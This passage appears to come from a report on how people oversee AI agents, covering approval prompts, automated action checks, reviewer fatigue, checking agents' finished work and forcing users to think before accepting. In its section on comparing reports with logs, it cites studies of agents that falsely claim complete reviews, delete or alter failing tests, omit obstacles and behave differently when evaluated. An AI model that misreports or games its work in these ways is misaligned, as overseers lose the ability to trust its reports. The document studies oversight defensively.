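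Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs, with 20 volunteers per design. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth design gave the same facts as the log but organised them around a statement of the steps' combined consequence, with links to the evidence, and lowered unsafe approvals to 24.2%.

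Simply supplying the information produced most of the improvement. The gain from the last change could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. That change also made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either design. People took longer to answer the better prompts, with a median of about 16 seconds for the short description and 33 for the consequence statement. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

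Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants stopped 60% when they answered every prompt. The experiments differ in many ways, but participants in these two studies probably did better partly because they had reason to expect problems. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of 18 actions in Yan's were unrequested. A developer who has seen 400 harmless prompts in a row does not expect problems, so a clearer prompt may help them less than these results suggest.

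### Approving plans and batches

A person can also approve a group of related actions at once. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was tedious, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

The researchers then built a model to determine when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. Each check takes some of the user's time, but without checks, an error can spread, and the user then has to find it, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the work. The model places checks where they minimise the total expected time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

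This comparison did not include prompts for every action, and it measured time and preference, not harm prevented. A schedule that saves time could still place a check just after the customer records are gone. The billing team could use such checkpoints for work it can redo and add a fixed stop before any irreversible action.

Plans are easier to read than commands, which may partly explain why users reject so many plans. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a line such as "remove old test accounts" doesn't specify which accounts. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions it specifies. Reviewing completed changes in batches, as in YoloFS, moves the effort to the end of the task, when the reviewer may face a long list and need a different kind of help to check the work.

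### Automatic checks for routine actions

The automated check in Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a second AI model that judges an action before it runs. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check, partly because developers can review and reverse such edits. For most other actions, the model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot influence its decision. A quick filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and the model reasons more carefully about any action the filter flags. If an action is blocked, the agent has to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

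In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. That sample is small, but the cases came from actual work, and the miss rate was higher than the 11% for the planted commands in the tester study.

### Breaks and shifts for reviewers

Supervising several agents adds to the mental load. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers for the Boston Consulting Group and defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users reported it, and those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro puts the share in software engineering and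 development at 18%.

Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026) reports that work requiring close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools but much lower productivity with four or more. These results are self-reported, and people in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired for other reasons. The survey did not measure how many harmful actions tired reviewers approve.

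Rogelberg also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who recommend keeping AI work to one block of the day and stepping back before a difficult decision. Mitchell and colleagues include shifts and rotation in their scheme. This advice is reasonable but untested for approval prompts. On the billing team, one person could handle the prompts for an hour with no other work, then brief a colleague on what the agent is doing and hand over. The tester study suggests ending a shift after a set number of prompts, perhaps 50, even if the hour isn't up. The benefit of rest is probably limited, though, because even early in a session the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

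### A worked example

Suppose the billing team's agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, and two are harmful. The expected number of harmful actions caught is two times the chance that a harmful action reaches a reviewer, times the chance that the reviewer then stops it. **Every rate in this table is an assumption.** The 5%, 17% and 89% come from Anthropic's tester study, which may not apply to a real team, and the 90% and 50% are invented for illustration.

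| Arrangement | Prompts a person answers | Assumed chance that a harmful action reaches the reviewer | Assumed chance that the reviewer stops it | Expected catches out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: a tired person sees every action | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Selective: a fresh person sees the riskiest actions | 50 | 90% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Selective, with prompts that show consequences | 50 | 90% | 50% | 0.90 |
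| Automated check on every action | 0 | 100% | 89% | 1.78 |

Selective prompting triples the expected catches while removing 95% of the prompts. At these rates, it catches more than uniform prompting as long as the sorting sends at least 30% of the harmful actions to the person. But if reviewers under uniform prompting caught 13.6% of harmful actions, the testers' average, instead of 5%, their expected catches would be 0.27, close to the 0.31 under selective prompting. Using the time saved to show people what an action will do brings the larger gain. The automated check does best here, though at a 0.4% false alarm rate it would also block about four harmless actions.

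Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion in a simulation with 125 mostly difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% of the dangerous ones when only 64% of actions were sent. The result depends on the assumed decline, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real people.

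### Whether to drop human approval

The case for no longer asking people for approval is strong for routine actions, because the testers would have added only six catches to the automated check's 937. Data from real usage also supports it. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, Anthropic did not assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

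Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable because some necessary information exists only in the user's head. An agent told to "clear out the old accounts", for example, can't tell from the instruction whether a customer who left in March and might return counts as old. A better model can guess more accurately, but it has no access to a decision that nobody has written down. Errors in Anthropic's own system support this argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

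Wang and colleagues also point out that all 21 systems they examined kept people involved in security decisions. That part of their case has weakened since April, because Claude Code now runs most actions without asking by default. But three kinds of decision still need a person:

- **Intent.** Somebody on the team has to say what the request meant when the agent's reading of it would change the outcome.
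- **Acceptable risk.** A model can estimate that a database change has a 1% chance of interrupting payments. Whether to accept that on the last day of the month is for the people who answer to customers.
- **High-stakes production changes.** For changes to live systems that could do serious damage, Anthropic itself still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

The third recommendation does not necessarily contradict the tester study, because carefully reviewing one database change, with the affected records and a tested backup in view, is a different task from answering the sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon. The single review is likely to go better, although none of these experiments measured it on live systems.

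A team that rarely sees a prompt can also grow complacent about the automated check, just as it did about the agent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Agents that don't stop to ask for permission can also do much more work. If the share of harmful actions that get through falls from 86% to 11%, but the agent attempts eight times as many actions, about as many harmful actions get through as before.

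The billing team can reduce this dependence by testing the automated check with known harmful commands in a copy of the system, much as it might test a human reviewer with planted errors. It can also withhold some permissions from the agent. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete customer records, a mistaken approval by a person or a model will not let the agent delete them.

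## Making an agent's finished work easier to check

Approval prompts let people review an action before it runs. Once the agent has finished, someone still has to decide whether the result is fit to release. Reading all of it closely can take longer than the agent took to write it, so reviewers have to choose what to check and how.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

p × L × d > c

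where p is the chance that the work contains an error, L is the loss if the error gets through, d is the chance that the check catches it, and c is what the check costs.

Suppose 3% of the agent's changes to the billing service contain an error, and each error costs $4,000 in refunds and staff time. Errors then cost an average of $120 per change. A half-hour review by a developer costs $40. If the review catches 60% of errors, it saves $72 on average and is worth doing. If it catches only 14%, which is about how often Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command, it saves $16.80, less than it costs. The review breaks even if it catches one error in three.

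A team with weak reviews does better to look for safeguards that raise d or lower c than to stop reviewing, which would leave it bearing the whole $120. Telling people to review more carefully certainly raises c and may raise d only a little.

The formula leaves out false alarms and what reviewers learn by reading the code. It also works badly as an average over all changes, because p and L differ greatly between a new invoice font and a new way of calculating charges. Finally, it doesn't separate the reviewer's losses from other people's. The reviewer spends the half hour, while customers and the company bear most of the loss, so a reviewer who considers only their own time and losses will check too little.

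*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. Earlier experiments had found that people followed wrong AI advice just as readily when it came with an explanation. In the paper's five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Their over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easy compared with solving the maze alone.

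Later work on agents supports part of this account. Hossain and colleagues found that more informative approval prompts raised both d and c, since people caught more unsafe requests but took longer to answer. But participants in a maze can see whether a suggested route runs into a wall, and most agent work can't be checked that directly. An agent's explanation of a billing change makes checking easier only if the reviewer can compare it with something the agent did not write.

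### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The value of d also depends on how often errors occur. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who almost never finds anything stops searching sooner and needs stronger evidence before deciding that something is there.

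Reading code is different from scanning an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a tendency to miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer matters to a team whose agent is improving. Suppose the billing agent's error rate drops from 3% to 1%, and reviewers catch 45% of errors instead of 60%. Out of 1,000 changes, between five and six errors get through instead of 12, so customers are better off. But each review costs $40 and now saves only $18 on average, down from $72. Even a review that caught every error would only break even. It is therefore sensible for developers to skip review unless the change could do much more than $4,000 of damage.

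A better agent therefore strengthens the case for running very low-effort checks on everything and high-effort checks on a few dangerous changes. Planting errors in the work may also help, because it gives reviewers something to find.

### Four shortcuts that developers take

Developers already save effort when reviewing agents' work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week for professional work, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers gave agents standing instructions, worked out plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. They relied on four shortcuts when reviewing.

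Some developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it did. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that he did not care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading, and developers who have spent an hour agreeing a plan have some reason to trust it. But the plan is no longer an accurate record if the agent departs from it. Another developer described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, forgot it and made a different one. The billing team's plan, for example, might specify rounding each charge once, at the end, while the code rounds it every day.

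Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But the tests will miss the double charge if none of them covers a customer who switches plans twice in a month. Passing tests are even weaker evidence when the agent wrote them, since it may have built the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, or when it changed a failing test to make it pass.

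A third habit was to skim the agent's summary, its stated reasons and the names of the functions it had changed. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a function that doesn't belong, but not a fault that looks like ordinary code, such as one that repeats a charge when the bank is slow to reply. Comparing the summary with the stated reasons doesn't help much either, because the agent produced both.

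When developers worked on something unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, yet he said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Such trust fails whenever the agent is wrong, because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to notice. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

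Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, and the formula partly supports this view, since each habit lowers c sharply. The interviews cannot show how much each habit lowers d, because nobody counted the errors that got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code that fed into a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked.

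### Smaller changes and traceable claims

The same developers broke large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. A change confined to two files takes less time to read, and a fault in it is easier to find. Several of the developers complained that when a reviewer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may alter other things as well, so the reviewer has to read everything again. Small pieces make this rereading shorter, as does a tool that shows only what has changed since the last review.

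When the work is split into separate changes, somebody still has to test them together, because changes that look fine alone can cause errors in combination. For example, if one change alters when the billing service records a payment and another alters when it retries a failed card, the two together may charge people twice.

In a report or an analysis, the equivalent of a small change is a claim with a link to its evidence. Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government shows what can happen when nobody checks the sources. The government had paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After publication, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. One invented book was attributed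 to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid part of the fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

Rudge caught the book because he knew the field, but anyone could have caught it by searching a library catalogue. That check takes a few minutes per reference, and software can do most of it. It is harder to notice when a real source does not support the claim it is cited for. A link to the exact passage helps because the reviewer can read one paragraph instead of a whole book. Links that nobody opens may do harm, for the reason behind Microsoft's warning about sources.

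A coding agent that reports "customers can now switch plans mid-month" might support the claim with a recorded test run in which an invented customer switches on the 14th and receives the right bill. A reviewer can check that bill with a calculator, without reading the code first.

### Tests the agent did not write

A test is most useful when its author has not seen the agent's code. Before the agent starts, someone in finance could work out by hand what ten customers should owe, including one who switches twice in a month and one who switches on 29 February. The agent's version has to produce the same ten totals. The examples might take a morning to prepare, but the team can reuse them for every later change.

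Teams often let agents write tests too, and then the tests need checking. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal software training who used coding agents to build a live platform for a healthcare practice. She could not realistically review the code, so she relied on tests, monitors and other agents. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. She would recreate a failure on purpose and confirm that the matching test then failed. The billing team could do the same by making the code charge a card twice in a private copy of the service. If every test still passes, the tests do not cover that fault.

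Ferris and Bonilla also cite research in which language models wrote less accurate tests when the prompt contained faulty code. This is a reason to give the test writer, human or AI, a description of what the code should do but not the code itself.

### Comparing the agent's report with its log

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did, and people are more likely to read this summary than any other record of the work. The system also keeps a log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Checking the summary against the log can expose false claims that someone who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt.

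Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Each model could take in all the files for a task at once. They counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line unique to it.

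| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Agent missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% would have misled the reader because the agent either falsely claimed the review was complete or didn't say it was incomplete. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

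Such behaviour looks much rarer in everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to search records of real sessions for agents that oversold their success. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, which published the study. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not get to work.

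Zhang counted only flagrant or consequential cases, across all kinds of work, while Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in tasks that called for completeness. A team therefore can't assume that four in five of its agent's summaries are misleading. But if it asks an agent to check every file for a security fault, it has good reason not to trust the agent's claim that it reviewed them all.

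This is one of the easiest checks to run. A short script can take the list of files in the request, cross off each one that appears in the log, and print the rest above the agent's summary, so that a person knows which files the agent didn't open. It can also list deleted tests and failed commands. The script won't show whether the agent understood what it opened, and many of the agents that opened every file read only some of the lines.

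Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

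An omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because the reviewer has no statement to check. If an agent preparing invoices can't find the current table of tax rates, uses last year's and doesn't mention it, the invoices will look normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Astra's behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour at work.

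The improvement in Codex suggests that a team should ask its agent to report obstacles. But the team shouldn't rely on the answer, because the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study had also been told to describe the scope of their reviews. A specific request, such as "List every file you could not open and every value you had to assume", may work better than a general one, because it at least produces a list that somebody can compare with the log.

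### Signals of where to look

If the billing agent changes 40 files and only three affect what customers pay, a reviewer with half an hour should spend most of it on those three. It is hard to find a trustworthy signal of which changes need the most attention, and an agent's own confidence is a poor one. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its reasons perhaps 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

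Signals from outside the agent are safer. The team can mark in advance the files that handle money or personal data, and software can flag any change to those files, any deleted tests, and any new code that no test covers. Developers in the interviews also watched for unusually long sessions, because they had found that agents tended to drift off task as a conversation grew. Others asked for a diagram of how data moves through the new code, which makes a large change easier to understand. If the agent draws the diagram from memory, it has the same weakness as the agent's summary. Software that draws it directly from the code avoids this problem.

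Every such signal also implies that unmarked work needs no review, which encourages the errors of omission described in research on automation bias. If one of the 37 unmarked files contains a fault, a reviewer who follows the signals will probably miss it. Checking one or two unmarked files at random is a quick test of whether the marks are in the right places.

### A second reviewer and shared errors

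A second reviewer is useful only for catching errors that the first one misses. In the earlier example, a review that catches 60% of errors leaves an expected loss of $48 per change. A second review that catches 60% of the remaining errors saves $28.80. If the two reviewers tend to overlook the same things, and the second catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the second review saves $9.60.

Paying $40 for half an hour of another developer's time is not worthwhile in either case. It becomes worthwhile if an error would cost $20,000, because an independent second review would then save $144. An AI review that costs $2 is worth running even at the lower figure, which is why teams are adding them so readily. The risk is that people will skip their own review because the AI reviewer approved the work, which would leave the team with no more checks than before.

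Shared errors are a particular problem when one agent reviews another's work. On the healthcare platform, a separate agent reviewed each change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent had written the code. This prevents the reviewer from picking up the first agent's arguments. But both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that they may have had the same blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator also asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, without showing any of them the others' answers.

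Using several companies' models should reduce the overlap, but it can't correct a mistake in the question. For example, every model may accept the faulty 90-day definition of a test account, while a person from the finance department would be more likely to object. Human reviewers have different weaknesses, such as fatigue and the prevalence effect, so they complement an AI reviewer better than a second copy of the same model does. They should form their own view before reading the AI system's verdict, for the same reasons that justify prompts that force reflection.

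Automated reviewers can also stop working without anyone noticing. On the healthcare platform, several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran was left out of the total. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly treated a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly attempted repairs, which disrupted the service.

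These failures suggest that a check should test the outcome, for example by restoring last night's backup and opening it, that its report should start from the list of checks that ought to have run, so that a missing result counts as a failure, and that a monitor that can be wrong should alert somebody before it makes repairs. The case covers one operator and one platform, and it cannot show whether her system had fewer faults than a conventional one, but it is a useful record of how sensible-looking checks went wrong.

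### When nobody can read every line

Some teams can no longer fully review their code with reasonable effort. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five software practitioners about how their teams cope. One estimated that reviewing a feature takes three to four times as long as generating it.

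Much of the checking now happens before the agent starts. The same practitioner now spends about two-thirds of his time refining the specification, because an agent will build from a vague one without objecting as an experienced colleague would. His team also has three agents propose plans and a fourth rank them, partly to notice when one has drifted from what the team wanted. Reading a two-page plan takes much less effort than reading the resulting code, and it is a reasonable substitute as long as something later checks that the code matches the plan.

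The teams have also turned repeated review comments into automatic rules. If reviewers keep objecting that new code reads the customer database directly, someone writes a rule that rejects such code before a person sees it. "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting," one interviewee said, referring to software that scans code for forbidden patterns. Each rule takes some effort to write but almost none to apply, and it works the same way on every file, even when there are enough files to tire a reviewer.

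People then concentrate on what the rules cannot cover, such as whether a change fits the overall design and whether the team could diagnose a failure later. Some check this using diagrams and architecture plans instead of the code. The interviewees worried about code that works although nobody can explain why, which raises the separate problem of making sure people still understand what the agent built. One described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months faster than anyone could review them, and the team eventually had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature.

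The operator of the healthcare platform could not read the code, but she arrived at a similar arrangement. She approved the approach before an agent started work and tried out each new feature on a private copy of the system. She also had to consent before anything went live or any lesson was added to the agents' standing instructions. The agents had no access to live patient data. This arrangement worked well for anything she could see on a screen, but the serious failures were in backups, audits and other things that she could not see.

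Both studies are small, and one of the five interviewees in Stolze and Strässle co-authored the paper. Neither study measured how many errors reached users. One interviewee warned that his team's methods depended on a modern, consistent codebase and would probably not work on an old system full of exceptions.

All of these teams scrutinize some code more closely than the rest. The practitioner who spends most of his time on specifications said that a short-lived prototype may not need line-by-line understanding, but that somebody must understand every statement in a database migration. The billing team could likewise read every line of the code that calculates charges or moves money, where L is large, and check the layout of the invoice page with only automatic rules and a quick look at the screen.

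## Making users think before they accept

A small change with good tests is easy to check, but a reviewer can still accept it without looking. Designers have therefore tried adding friction, in the form of steps that slow users down so that they think before accepting. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor stop and consider other diagnoses.

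### Why people who could check often don't

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 936 examples of tasks, and participants said they had thought critically about 59% of them.

The more confident people were that the AI tool could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, for example a drop from 60% of tasks to about 43%. People reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's answer.

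These are correlations between self-reported measures, and part of the pattern is harmless. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to make a paragraph sound more professional has good reason to be confident and little to check.

The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are useful to a designer. The most common was trust in the tool, which 83 people mentioned, while 55 said the task was trivial and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said, "I use AI to save time and don't have much room to ponder". Another 58 mentions were about struggling to judge the answer, often because the person didn't know the subject. Friction can remind a trusting reviewer to think, but it can't help one who doesn't know the programming language, and it takes time from people who already have too little.

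### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, on what people do when an AI assistant is wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, bypassing both intuition and deliberation. Surrender differs from outsourcing a piece of reasoning, in Kirschner's sense, because someone who outsources may still judge the result.

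Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The correct answer is five minutes, and the tempting one is 100. Participants with an assistant could consult it or ignore it. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

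In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory, some with an assistant and some without. Those with an assistant consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 80% of the time. People without an assistant answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. People with one answered 71% correctly when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

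The 80% figure probably overstates surrender. The assistant's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, so some participants would have given it anyway. Others may have read the explanation and found it convincing. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better guide to the harm, even though it includes puzzles on which participants ignored the assistant.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how selective people were about the advice. In the third, money and feedback together made people more selective. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed right advice 92% of the time, compared with 88%. This means they were better at telling good advice from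 bad, which is a rarer result than greater suspicion of all advice. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) suggests that the extra confidence helps explain why a software team may notice too late that it no longer understands its own system.

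### Four kinds of friction at one decision

Suppose some card payments fail because the customer's bank is slow to reply. The billing agent proposes to fix this by charging the card again if the bank has not replied within ten seconds. This is a mistake because the first charge may have gone through, in which case the customer would pay twice. A developer has to accept or reject the fix.

With pre-commitment, the developer records an answer before seeing the agent's. The developer reads a description of the problem on the review page and types what the service should do after ten seconds: "Ask the bank whether the first charge went through." The page then shows this answer next to the agent's fix, which is to try again, so the disagreement is hard to miss. The developer can keep the original answer or change it. But if the developer had also typed "try again", the agent's identical mistake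 would have looked like confirmation.

A simpler method is to delay the agent's fix. The page shows the problem at once and the fix 30 seconds later, so that the developer has time to form a view first. The developer may instead do something unrelated while waiting, such as checking email.

The page can instead hide the fix behind a button and let the developer choose when to see it. Someone who knows payments well might work out an answer before clicking, but anyone in a hurry can click immediately. This design works poorly for agents, because the agent has often finished the work by the time anyone reviews it. A team can more easily hide a second agent's verdict on a change than the change itself.

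The last kind of friction shows the developer the fix but keeps the "accept" button inactive until they answer a question such as "What evidence would change your decision?" A good answer would be "a payment that the bank confirmed after more than ten seconds", because the developer can search the payment log for one. However, the button would also activate if the developer answered "Nothing". A more demanding version requires programmers to explain an agent's code before they use it.

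### The founding experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared the first three designs with ordinary AI advice. The study analysed answers from 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

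In some conditions, participants saw the advice immediately with an explanation, and one of these also included a warning when the system was uncertain. In others, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or press a button to see the advice. One condition had no AI. Each participant worked under two conditions, chosen at random.

When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people given ordinary advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given advice with friction. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with friction. But people without AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so friction undid less than half of the harm done by the bad advice. The three friction designs did not differ significantly.

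Friction did not raise overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. A quarter of the scored meals came with wrong advice, so these averages imply that friction made people slightly less accurate on the other meals, at roughly 67% instead of 72%.

People in the experiment found the friction designs more complex than ordinary advice, but average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment's best-known finding, that people disliked the designs that helped them most, therefore slightly overstates the data. However, the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a team that chooses a review tool by asking developers which one they prefer could easily choose a worse one.

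Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On meals with wrong advice, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right. Low scorers improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved substantially at finding the ingredient alone, so the benefits were unequal mainly in the harder version of the task.

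One response is to adapt the friction to the person. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the Harvard group later built a system that uses probe questions to estimate how heavily someone will rely on the AI, so it can intervene more when needed.

### Newer tests, including disappointing ones

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested the effect of questioning people's own reasoning. Its 402 participants judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone first gave an answer, chose the features that supported it, such as living area or kitchen quality, and rated their confidence.

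One group then saw an AI model's prediction and an explanation of it. A chat system asked another group, who never saw the prediction, how their confidence would change if they considered a feature they had left out or dropped one they had used. It then showed them how the same change affected the model's confidence, along with evidence from past sales.

The questioned group agreed with the model's wrong predictions 54% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that saw the predictions. But they also disagreed with the model's right predictions more often (28% compared with 20%). The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the questions had no significant effect on how well people learned to judge prices without help.

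The comparison group also answered first, but when the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 41% of the time, so committing to an answer did not stop people from deferring. It is less clear how much the questions themselves helped, because the questioned group never saw the model's prediction, and hiding it may account for part of the difference.

The benefit was again uneven. Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who had some knowledge of the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a university degree. Participants found the questions mentally demanding, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred a plain recommendation. Some complained of too much information, and one said the system "made me doubt my answers more".

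Other tests have found similar trade-offs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

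*Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing functions, which add friction, can worsen automation bias in some settings, and links this effect to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for agents. In the experiment, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and the rest answered none.

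Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a type of friction by how much users like it. Combining the two kinds seemed no better and possibly worse.

The card payment example suggests one reason why assumptions might be the better target. Asking "What does this plan take for granted?" leads fairly directly to the agent's mistaken belief that no reply means no charge. Asking "What if the service waited a minute instead?" leads to a discussion of waiting times, and the developer might choose a longer wait with which some people are still charged twice.

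### What friction costs

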